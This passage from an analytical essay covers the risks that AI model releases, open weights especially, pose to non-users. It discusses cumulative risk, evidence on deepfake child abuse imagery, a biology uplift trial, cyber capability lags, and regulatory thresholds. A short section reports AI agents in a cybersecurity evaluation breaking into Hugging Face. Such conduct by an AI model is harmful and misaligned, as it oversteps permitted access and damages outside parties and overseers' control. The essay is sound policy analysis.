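Ignoring very small probabilities isn't a satisfactory solution either. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for something enormous. A timid theory recommends giving up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B,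 and B better than C, without A being better than C. So a developer that takes one-in-a-million risks of catastrophe seriously can't expect a formula free of strange results. That is a reason for humility about extreme cases, but it casts little doubt on the example of the 1,000 deaths, because the probability that people will die isn't tiny across the whole population.

### Deciding many cases at once

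Whether to consider risk across the whole population may depend on who is deciding. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) discusses whom machines such as self-driving cars act for when they make decisions, which she calls the "moral proxy problem". They could act for "low-level" agents, such as the owner of one car, or for "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control the choices of many machines together.

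In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. Many people would choose the first accident, although choosing the second would save more people on average, 1.5, and Thoma thinks this cautious choice is neither irrational nor immoral. But the same caution looks unreasonable if a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance. Always choosing the first accident would save 100 people, whereas always choosing the second would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

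Thoma gives a similar example in which a car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A single driver might stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane can be expected to kill 300 people and changing lanes 200.

A developer is a high-level agent in Thoma's sense, because it decides how its model will treat every request. Suppose that people ask a hosted model 100 million times a week to write a message in somebody else's name, and that one request in a million leads to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened. A user who wants help writing a birthday message in her sister's name can ignore a risk that small. The developer has to account for 100 victims a week, and it can't justify its policy by pointing out that each request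 is almost certainly harmless. A developer that publishes weights has less control over later requests, but it still makes a single decision to let everybody have the model.

Thoma's examples assume that the repeated cases are independent, but failures across copies of one model often aren't. If a single hidden flaw determined the result of all 100 rescues, always choosing the second accident would give a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving none. It would then be reasonable again to choose to save 100 people for certain. The high-level perspective therefore supports counting expected deaths when harms are independent, but is much less useful for judging a flaw that every copy shares.

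She also sees drawbacks in leaving such decisions to designers. Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, and a central policy overrides those differences, so some philosophers would let each owner adjust the settings. This argument is stronger when the owner's safety is at stake. If users could choose how much risk of fraud their requests imposed on strangers, the strangers would still have no say in that risk.

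Another problem is who should be held responsible. Thoma thinks it unfair to hold designers responsible for the total if they had to design for individual users, or to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases. For releases, this suggests that if a company sets one policy for everyone because that produces better results overall, it should be held responsible for the overall results.

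### From one release to the next

The same arithmetic applies to a series of releases. Häggström warns against using a number like Aaronson's Faust parameter, the 2% risk of extinction that Aaronson would accept from AI, to judge releases one by one. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it will presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for the next Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models too, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries a 2% risk, independent of the others, then after 35 of them the probability of at least one catastrophe is

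1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 50.7%.

Aaronson's limit, as Häggström reports it, applies to continued AI development as a whole. For the total risk from 35 releases to stay at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

Much smaller risks also add up. For 100 releases at 1 in 20,000 each, the total is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100 ≈ 0.499%,

or about 1 in 200.

These totals assume that the risks are independent. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945, some physicists on the project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question, concluded that ignition was very unlikely and recommended more work, and the test went ahead. Suppose they had put the risk at one in a million. A hundred identical tests would still have carried a total risk of one in a million, rather than about 1 in 10,000, because the first would have shown whether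 such a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If 35 releases all depended on one unknown fact in this way, the total risk would stay at 2%.

AI releases probably lie between the two extremes. GPT-4's release didn't cause a catastrophe, which is some evidence that releasing similar models won't either. It is weaker evidence about a more capable model, which may be the first that could cause one. Some later models also add little risk because people can already do the same harm with earlier ones.

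The total risk also depends on how long each model stays available. Suppose developers release ten models at the start of each year for ten years, and each carries an independent 1-in-20,000 risk of disaster for every year that people can use it. If the developers host the models and retire each one after a year, there are 100 model-years of exposure and the total risk is about 0.5%. If they publish the weights and people keep using all of the models, there are 550 model-years by the end of the decade and the total risk is about 2.7%. The second figure is too high if people abandon most old models, as they usually do, but developers can't ensure that people stop using a model after its weights are published.

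Ex ante contractualists can accept adding risks across releases more easily than adding them across people, since the risks from successive releases fall on the same person. If 1,000 releases each gave a woman an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, her total risk would be about 1 in 1,000, and she could object to that total without counting anyone else's risk. And because contractualists have to justify a general principle, they can't defend "release whenever the individual risk is below one in a million" by considering only the first release it permits. This makes their view less permissive about the practice of releasing models. But they still can't distinguish 1,000 releases whose risks are scattered across people from 1,000 that might each kill everyone, if each person's risk is the same.

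### A total that no single developer produced

Suppose that 20 developers made the 100 releases, five each. Each developer created a risk of roughly 1 in 4,000, and the combined risk was 1 in 200. If society should tolerate a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, every developer can show that it stayed well below the limit, even though the combined risk is five times the limit.

Small risks could already be adding up across companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. If each allowed itself an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe per year, an invented figure, the total would be about 1.2% a year and about 11% over ten years. A company that assesses only its own models would never calculate this total. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small.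 No developer can show this for everyone's releases combined, because it doesn't know what the others will do.

The threshold causes the gap. On McCarthy's view, each release must do enough good to outweigh its own expected harm, and a small contribution to the risk counts in full no matter how many others there are. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 1-in-20,000 risk amounts to 400,000 expected deaths, and the developer must answer for those whatever its competitors do. A developer that judges itself by a threshold can treat the same risk as zero. Smith's threshold doesn't require adding up the risks, since normic risk doesn't build up as probability does, but then something other than rights has to account for the growing chance of disaster.

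A threshold can still be useful if somebody divides the total acceptable risk among the developers. If the total limit is 1 in 1,000 and 100 releases are expected, each release could carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. A release with a risk of 1 in 20,000 would use up five times its share. Even without a law, a developer could ask what limit would keep the total risk acceptable if every developer adopted it. The small size of its own contribution would not justify a laxer limit.

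Dividing the risk budget into shares is harder, because nobody knows how many models developers will release, and an early release could use up most of it. An equal share for each release would reward a company for splitting one model into several, while an equal share for each company would favour small firms with little to offer. Thoma counts regulators among her high-level agents, and here even the largest developer doesn't act at a high enough level, since it controls only its own releases. Only an authority over all the developers could set the budget and refuse a release that would exceed it.

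## What is known about harm to non-users

A regulator dividing a risk budget among developers would need some idea of how much risk each release carries, as would a developer applying Song's threshold or McCarthy's sum. Surveys, hotlines and incident reports describe harm that people have already suffered. Laboratory trials and model tests measure ability, and a model can do alarmingly well without anyone getting hurt. There is a good deal of evidence that people have used AI to make sexual images of children, whereas the main evidence about biological weapons comes from tests.

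### Asking children

UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, and the polling firm Ipsos ran household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates from the answers that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In some of the countries, this had happened to 1 child in 25.

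The surveys belong to a larger project, and UNICEF published its results from 21 countries in *Through Children's Eyes* in September 2026. The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social* gives a figure of 1.1 million children in nine countries for AI-made sexual imagery. The two estimates cover different sets of countries, so the lower one doesn't mean the problem has shrunk. They also don't show how fast it has grown, because the researchers did not ask about AI imagery in the first round of surveys, in 2020 and 2021.

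A survey like this is much better than a count of complaints, because across the 21 countries, children or their families reported fewer than 1% of cases of abuse through digital technology to the police, a social worker or a helpline. But a child can tell an interviewer only about the deepfakes she has heard of, and she may be wrong about how they were made. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) acknowledges that the sample leaves out children who don't use the internet. Other people may have photographs of those children too. The published totals also don't distinguish images made with an open model from those made with a hosted one.

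UNICEF also found that children who had suffered abuse through digital technology were four times as likely as others to have suicidal thoughts or behaviours. That figure covers abuse ranging from unwanted pictures to extortion, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deepfakes. Some of the children may also have been in distress beforehand, which can make a child easier to exploit. Still, the finding is a strong reason not to treat a faked picture as a minor harm.

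### What a hotline finds

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity legally permitted to search for and assess child sexual abuse material. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that its analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse in 2025. This was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of them were in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

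If the yearly totals include all the videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. This drop doesn't establish that offenders are making fewer pictures, because the count depends on where analysts look, and they record an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata shows that it is. As the images become harder to tell from photographs, analysts will probably record more of them as photographs. Offenders also share a great deal through encrypted channels that no hotline can see. The IWF's total is therefore a minimum for the material in circulation, and it doesn't measure how many children the material depicts.

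Reports from the public have risen faster. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made material in 2025, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The IWF also helps run Report Remove, a service for people under 18 in Britain who want sexual pictures of themselves taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports about pictures that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate has about doubled. Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software, and some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the service.

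### Which models offenders choose

The IWF's report is more useful on whether open release matters. It describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice", which agrees with Casper and colleagues' findings. On some forums its analysts watch, offenders warn one another against cloud-based models because a company could keep records and trace users, and some forums ban people who try to use such models for this purpose. So monitoring seems to deter some offenders.

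On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims. Models trained on pictures of the abuse of one survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia and who is now in her twenties, are still free to download. Whoever publishes such a model puts other people at risk of grave harm.

Many offenders are unlike those who spend their time on secret forums. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that undress people in photographs, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In South Korea the following year, Telegram networks targeted people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and most of those the police eventually arrested were teenagers. A boy who uses such an app probably doesn't know or care whether the model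 behind it is open. These cases also show that the risk can fall unevenly, since the victims often knew the people who made the pictures.

The Internet Watch Foundation argues that AI-made abuse material endangers children even when it depicts no real child, because it reinforces viewers' sexual interest in children. It cites, among other evidence, a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had gone on to seek it. The survey preceded today's image models and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have sought contact anyway. A clearer danger is that police must spend time working out whether the child in a picture is real while other children wait for help.

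### Fraud without a denominator

Bengio and colleagues describe fraudsters who stole money by using deepfakes to impersonate executives. It is harder to estimate one person's risk from such cases, because a collection of incidents, such as the 499 that Li and colleagues studied, omits the much larger number that didn't become public and the number of people whom fraudsters tried and failed to deceive. Victims also can't report a fraud until they discover it, and a woman who has sent money to a cloned voice may believe for weeks that she was speaking to her grandson.

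Even a perfect count of people deceived by cloned voices would measure only the total risk from cloning. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that cloning adds, depends on how many of those people the same callers would have deceived with an older method, which victims cannot report.

### An intrusion that began in a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on computers without a person directing each step.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack some days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reports on the incident in August.

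The harm came from a test, not from anyone's use of a released model, so there was no customer or downloader to blame. This makes it easier to say who imposed the risk than in the fraudster's case.

The incident also suggests that a developer may endanger outsiders while it trains and tests a model, even if it withholds the model and so removes the danger from people who would download it. Developers need tests to find out what a release would do, and publishing a powerful model without any would be worse, but they can choose safer conditions for the tests. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such things happen, since that depends on how many similar evaluations developers have run and how well they isolated them.

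### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers need to study whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon before anyone is harmed. The most direct public evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample had come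 from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

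The trial was inconclusive because the work proved much harder than expected. When Hong and colleagues decided how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models are unhelpful.

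Several of the other results suggest that the models do help a little. With them, 68.8% of participants kept a culture of cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without them, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that participants with models succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as those without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

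Participants' accounts help to explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because much of the work depends on manual skill and on recognising what healthy cells look like. The models also made frequent mistakes about assembling DNA, which a novice would struggle to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that four hours of training did not give participants enough skill to get good answers from a model.

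The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. But they worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, while a determined group could take years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial used hosted models, but their filters were off, so in one respect they resembled openly released models whose safeguards someone has removed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If that is right, people can probably now download models about as capable as those in the trial. The trial gives less reassurance about releasing more capable models.

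### What OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes tests OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025 to see how dangerous the model could become if people tampered with it. According to Zhang's summary, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang says OpenAI concluded that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk, but OpenAI still published the weights.

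The comparison with other open models suggests that gpt-oss added little marginal risk, at least for the skills tested. But the novices in the trial also had models that did very well on written biology questions, and they still had no clear advantage in the lab. So a model that scores close to an expert doesn't necessarily make an amateur as dangerous as one. Such a score may be a better guide to the risk from people who already have some training, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

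OpenAI's tests examined the model, and the biology trial examined novices working alone. Neither measured how well a small group with some training, money and patience would do, though such groups are among the people one would worry about most. Zhang argues that before running a test, developers should specify the attacker, including their skills, organisation, funds and time, so that others can see which dangers the result covers.

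A good test result would settle less than a bad one. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model may fail to perform a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that, despite extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

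### How long a filter can protect non-users

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on skills that a computer attacker would need. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

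The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them, and the networks had no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

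This lag limits how long the safeguards on a closed model can protect people who don't use it. Suppose an ability to exploit a certain kind of software flaw first appears in a closed model in February and in an open, downloadable model in June. The closed model's filters can keep that ability from attackers for four months at most, and for less time if somebody gets past them. From June, attackers can use the open model instead. The filters still protect non-users against whatever the closed model can do that the open one can't.

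AISI calls the interval preparation time for defenders. If a bank with early access to the hosted model finds and repairs the flaws in its systems within three months, it is ready before the open model arrives, but a hospital that needs six months is two months late. Cost won't deter attackers for long either. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing.

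The July estimate covers only cyber skills, and AISI says it doesn't apply to other abilities. It may not hold for the newest cyber skills either, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI would not predict how soon open models would match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart have since tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models at developing attacks on software. The gap in scores can't be converted directly into a lag in months, but it suggests that filters on the most capable closed models may protect non-users for longer than the July estimate implies.

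The lag also depends on what developers decide to publish. If the company with the strongest open model waited three months before releasing its next one, the filters on every comparable hosted model would stay useful for longer. Releasing a strong open model therefore adds to other people's risk partly by making competitors' safeguards less effective.

### Which individual risks have a number

Among these harms, only sexual deepfakes of children come with a figure that one can read as an individual risk. Where 1 child in 25 was a victim within a year, the average risk for an internet-using child was 4%. With about 1,000 children in each national sample, and treating it as a simple random sample, the margin of error is roughly

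1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points either way. The average hides differences between children. If three quarters of the victims were girls, in a population with equal numbers of girls and boys, the risk would be 6% for a girl and 2% for a boy.

This is the risk from all tools together, and the surveys don't say how to divide it among releases. But the total is large enough for even a modest share to matter. Suppose that people regard a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of such abuse as high. One model would reach that level for the average child if people used it in only a fortieth of the cases, since

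4% × 1/40 = 0.1%.

A widely used image model could put millions of children at high individual risk, even if its developer had no particular child in mind. The model would add less risk if some of the people who used it to harm children would otherwise have used another tool.

The risk of fraud can be estimated in principle, because fraud is common and victims usually discover that their money has gone. Surveys that asked how the fraudster made contact could give a fair idea of the total risk from cloned voices, but not of how much a given release added. The risk from intrusions is harder to estimate. AISI's tests show how far a model can get in a simulated network, but turning that into the risk to one patient would require knowing how many attackers there are, which hospitals they choose and how well those hospitals defend themselves. An intrusion would also harm a hospital's patients together,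 so the average risk across the whole population would be a poor guide to the danger any of them faced.

For man-made epidemics, the evidence doesn't support any numerical estimate of the risk. The biology trial's pooled result is a ratio, and we can't convert it into a risk without knowing the baseline risk it multiplies. If the yearly chance that a novice causes an epidemic is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and the ratio carried over to the real world, the chance with AI would be about 1.4 in 10,000. If the chance without AI is 1 in 10 million, it would rise to about 1.4 in 10 million. The uncertainty about the ratio is small compared with the thousandfold difference between these baselines, and we couldn't learn from a trial with volunteers which is closer to the truth.

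The history of past releases doesn't fill the gap either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observed in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and cautioned against taking this as evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, because a run of harmless releases does rule out some high estimates. If 100 similar releases had each carried an independent 3% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them unharmed would have been

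0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%.

If each release carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance that a hundred releases would all be harmless would be about 90%. At a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, it would be 99.99%. A hundred harmless releases therefore give hardly any reason to prefer one estimate of the risk to the other. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the next release would carry 8 million expected deaths at the higher risk and 8,000 at the lower.

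## Where regulators, lawmakers and developers have drawn the line

A regulator who oversees a chemical works beside a housing estate needs a number for how high a risk must be to count as high, though a philosopher can leave that open. British regulators set two different limits long before anyone had to decide about AI models. American lawmakers and AI developers have mostly named a harm or a model's ability without giving a probability.

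### Two limits for industrial hazards

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work activities, including risks to the public. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risk into three regions. For a member of the public who has to bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", HSE treats a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. It regards a chance below 1 in 1,000,000 a year as broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further action. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable.

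In that middle region, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites. It valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to be up to ten times the benefits before an operator could refuse. At ten times, the operator would have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death prevented. McCarthy's requirement that the good sufficiently outweigh the burden has a similar structure, though he never gave a figure.

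The second limit concerns accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people, at a single major industrial site or on a single transport route, is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. To see what this adds, imagine a railway that carries a toxic gas through 20 towns. In each town there is a 1-in-50,000 chance a year of a leak that kills the 50 people living nearest the line. Each of those people faces a risk of 1 in 50,000, well inside the individual limit. But the yearly chance of such an accident somewhere on the line is about

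20 × 1/50,000 = 1/2,500,

which is twice what the second limit allows.

HSE gives several reasons for not relying on individual risk alone. The total risk across a population can be unacceptable even if each person's average share is low. The risk may fall unfairly on children, old people or others who are especially vulnerable. A disaster can also destroy public trust in the institutions that were supposed to prevent it. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in much more danger than the average.

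HSE usually avoids this problem by assessing a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. For an image model that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, that person might be a girl whose classmates use the app.

HSE based the figure of 1 in 5,000 on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not on a theory of rights. Parliament had discussed the risks of these installations, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE published its figures for nuclear power after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended guidelines on individual and social risk and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. The people exposed therefore had at least an indirect say in these limits, whereas people who don't use AI models have rarely had a say in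 developers' thresholds.

HSE warns that the limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit even a burst dam. Any use of it for AI is therefore just an illustration. The withdrawn guidance extended it to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For an accident that kills N people or more, the limit per year is then

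1/5,000 × 50/N.

This gives a limit of 1 in 500,000 for 5,000 deaths and about 1 in 800 billion for the death of all 8 billion people. Nobody could show that a new technology met a limit as low as the second.

The second limit also had less force than the first. Although HSE saw that considering individual risk was not enough, it told its inspectors that current policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". It hoped that operators would make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

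When a council asks about building new homes near a hazardous site, HSE generally advises against a significant development if residents would face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of death a year. That is ten times stricter than its limit for members of the public generally, because refusing permission before anyone has moved in costs much less than altering a plant that already has neighbours. A developer that has not yet published its model's weights is in a similar position to a council that has not yet granted permission.

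### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

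- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the Act close to California's text. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

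Fifty deaths is the same number HSE uses, but HSE joins it to a frequency and the American laws do not. The difference is easy to see when one converts the legal figure into an individual risk. If a release were certain to kill 50 people, who could be anyone alive, each person's chance of being among them would be

50 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1/160,000,000.

That is 1/160 of the yearly risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so someone looking only at individual risk could dismiss a disaster that both states treat as catastrophic. This is why California's definition needs to be about group risk.

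The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched dangers, but a developer can't tell from them whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of 51 deaths is material, or whether a 1-in-1,000,000 chance is. A definition without a number is easier to defend when nobody can estimate the probability. But each company must then decide how much risk is too much, so two companies could publish equally honest reports and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

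The single-incident requirement excludes most of the harm for which there is good evidence. Suppose fraudsters used one voice-cloning model to take $2,000 each from 600,000 people. The losses would come to $1.2 billion, but no single call would come near the threshold. The calls would also fall outside the listed kinds of conduct, because a human directed them. A cyberattack that a criminal gang closely supervised would fall outside them too, even if it killed hundreds of hospital patients. The definition also doesn't cover the sexual deepfakes that UNICEF found in its surveys of children, however many there are. Other laws deal with fraud and abuse images, but a developer that reported no catastrophic risk under SB 53 would have told non-users very little about the harms they are most likely to suffer.

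These laws also regulate disclosure more than release. Zhang notes that governments have so far dealt with weapons and cyber misuse mainly by requiring transparency, and have seldom specified particular safeguards. Thomson thought that throwing a log into the road was wrong largely because it was illegal. On that view, these laws do little to settle whether releasing a dangerous model is wrong, because a company can file every required document and then publish the model without breaking them.

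### Levels of ability

Companies' own policies usually consist of if-then commitments, which require the company to adopt stated safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability. Zhang notes that a company may restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold and may withhold it from the public if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of the model's cyber abilities.

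The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, for instance by giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical level if it could open an unprecedented route, such as enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new biological agent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's legal threshold for catastrophe, so an attack that killed 200 people would meet only California's.

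The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves each company that signs it to set its own risk thresholds. The company must define tiers of systemic risk, at least partly in terms of what its model can do, and justify them. Before it puts the model on the market, it must decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a margin of safety for what its tests may have missed. If they are not, it must reduce them first. The risks to consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

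The Code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to Tse and colleagues, it also covers open models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must evaluate and attack-test them and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues explain that for open weights, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to the businesses that will build on the model.

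A capability threshold measures only part of a risk. Take two releases of the same model. In one, a company gives access to 1,000 vetted researchers. In the other, 10 million people download the weights. Suppose, generously to the researchers' critics, that one person in a million in either group would attempt a biological attack, that the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The additional expected deaths are

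vetted access: 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 0.05

open weights: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 500.

In this invented example, the model's ability is the same in both cases, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of 10,000. The threshold doesn't account for how many people get the model, how many of them intend harm, how well others can defend themselves or who will suffer. It also ignores lesser abilities that many people misuse. For example, a model that can only imitate voices can stay below every weapons threshold and still be used to defraud strangers of large sums.

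Companies still have a good reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test whether a model solves virology problems but can't test how many terrorists there are. However, the tests are becoming less decisive. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning from February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under its current methods. A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold needs an explicit policy for handling that uncertainty.

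### A lower threshold for open weights

The main principle of the framework by Tse and colleagues is that open-weight models should have a lower threshold, because an ability that is safe enough when the model runs on a company's own servers may be too dangerous to publish. The developer must also fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and attack its safeguards to test what it might become.

The framework considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can be made to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together pose more risk than society can absorb. A threshold based only on capability leaves out much of this. The developer then classes the model as green, yellow or red. It may publish a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model calls for a restricted or staged release, and the developer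 must hold back a red one until it has reduced the risk and evaluated the model again.

Tse and colleagues illustrate the yellow zone with GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which helped write the framework. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Releasing the model in stages let the company stop along the way, but didn't by itself give non-users a say, because Z.AI chose the partners and decided when the evaluations were good enough.

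The framework refers to "the receiving society" as though there were only one, and doesn't resolve how a developer should judge the risk when countries differ in resilience. A country with good hospitals and strict controls on ordering DNA may be able to absorb a risk that would overwhelm its neighbour, but both receive the same model. A developer that goes by its own country can expose people elsewhere to more risk than they can withstand, while one that goes by the least resilient country may never be able to publish a capable model.

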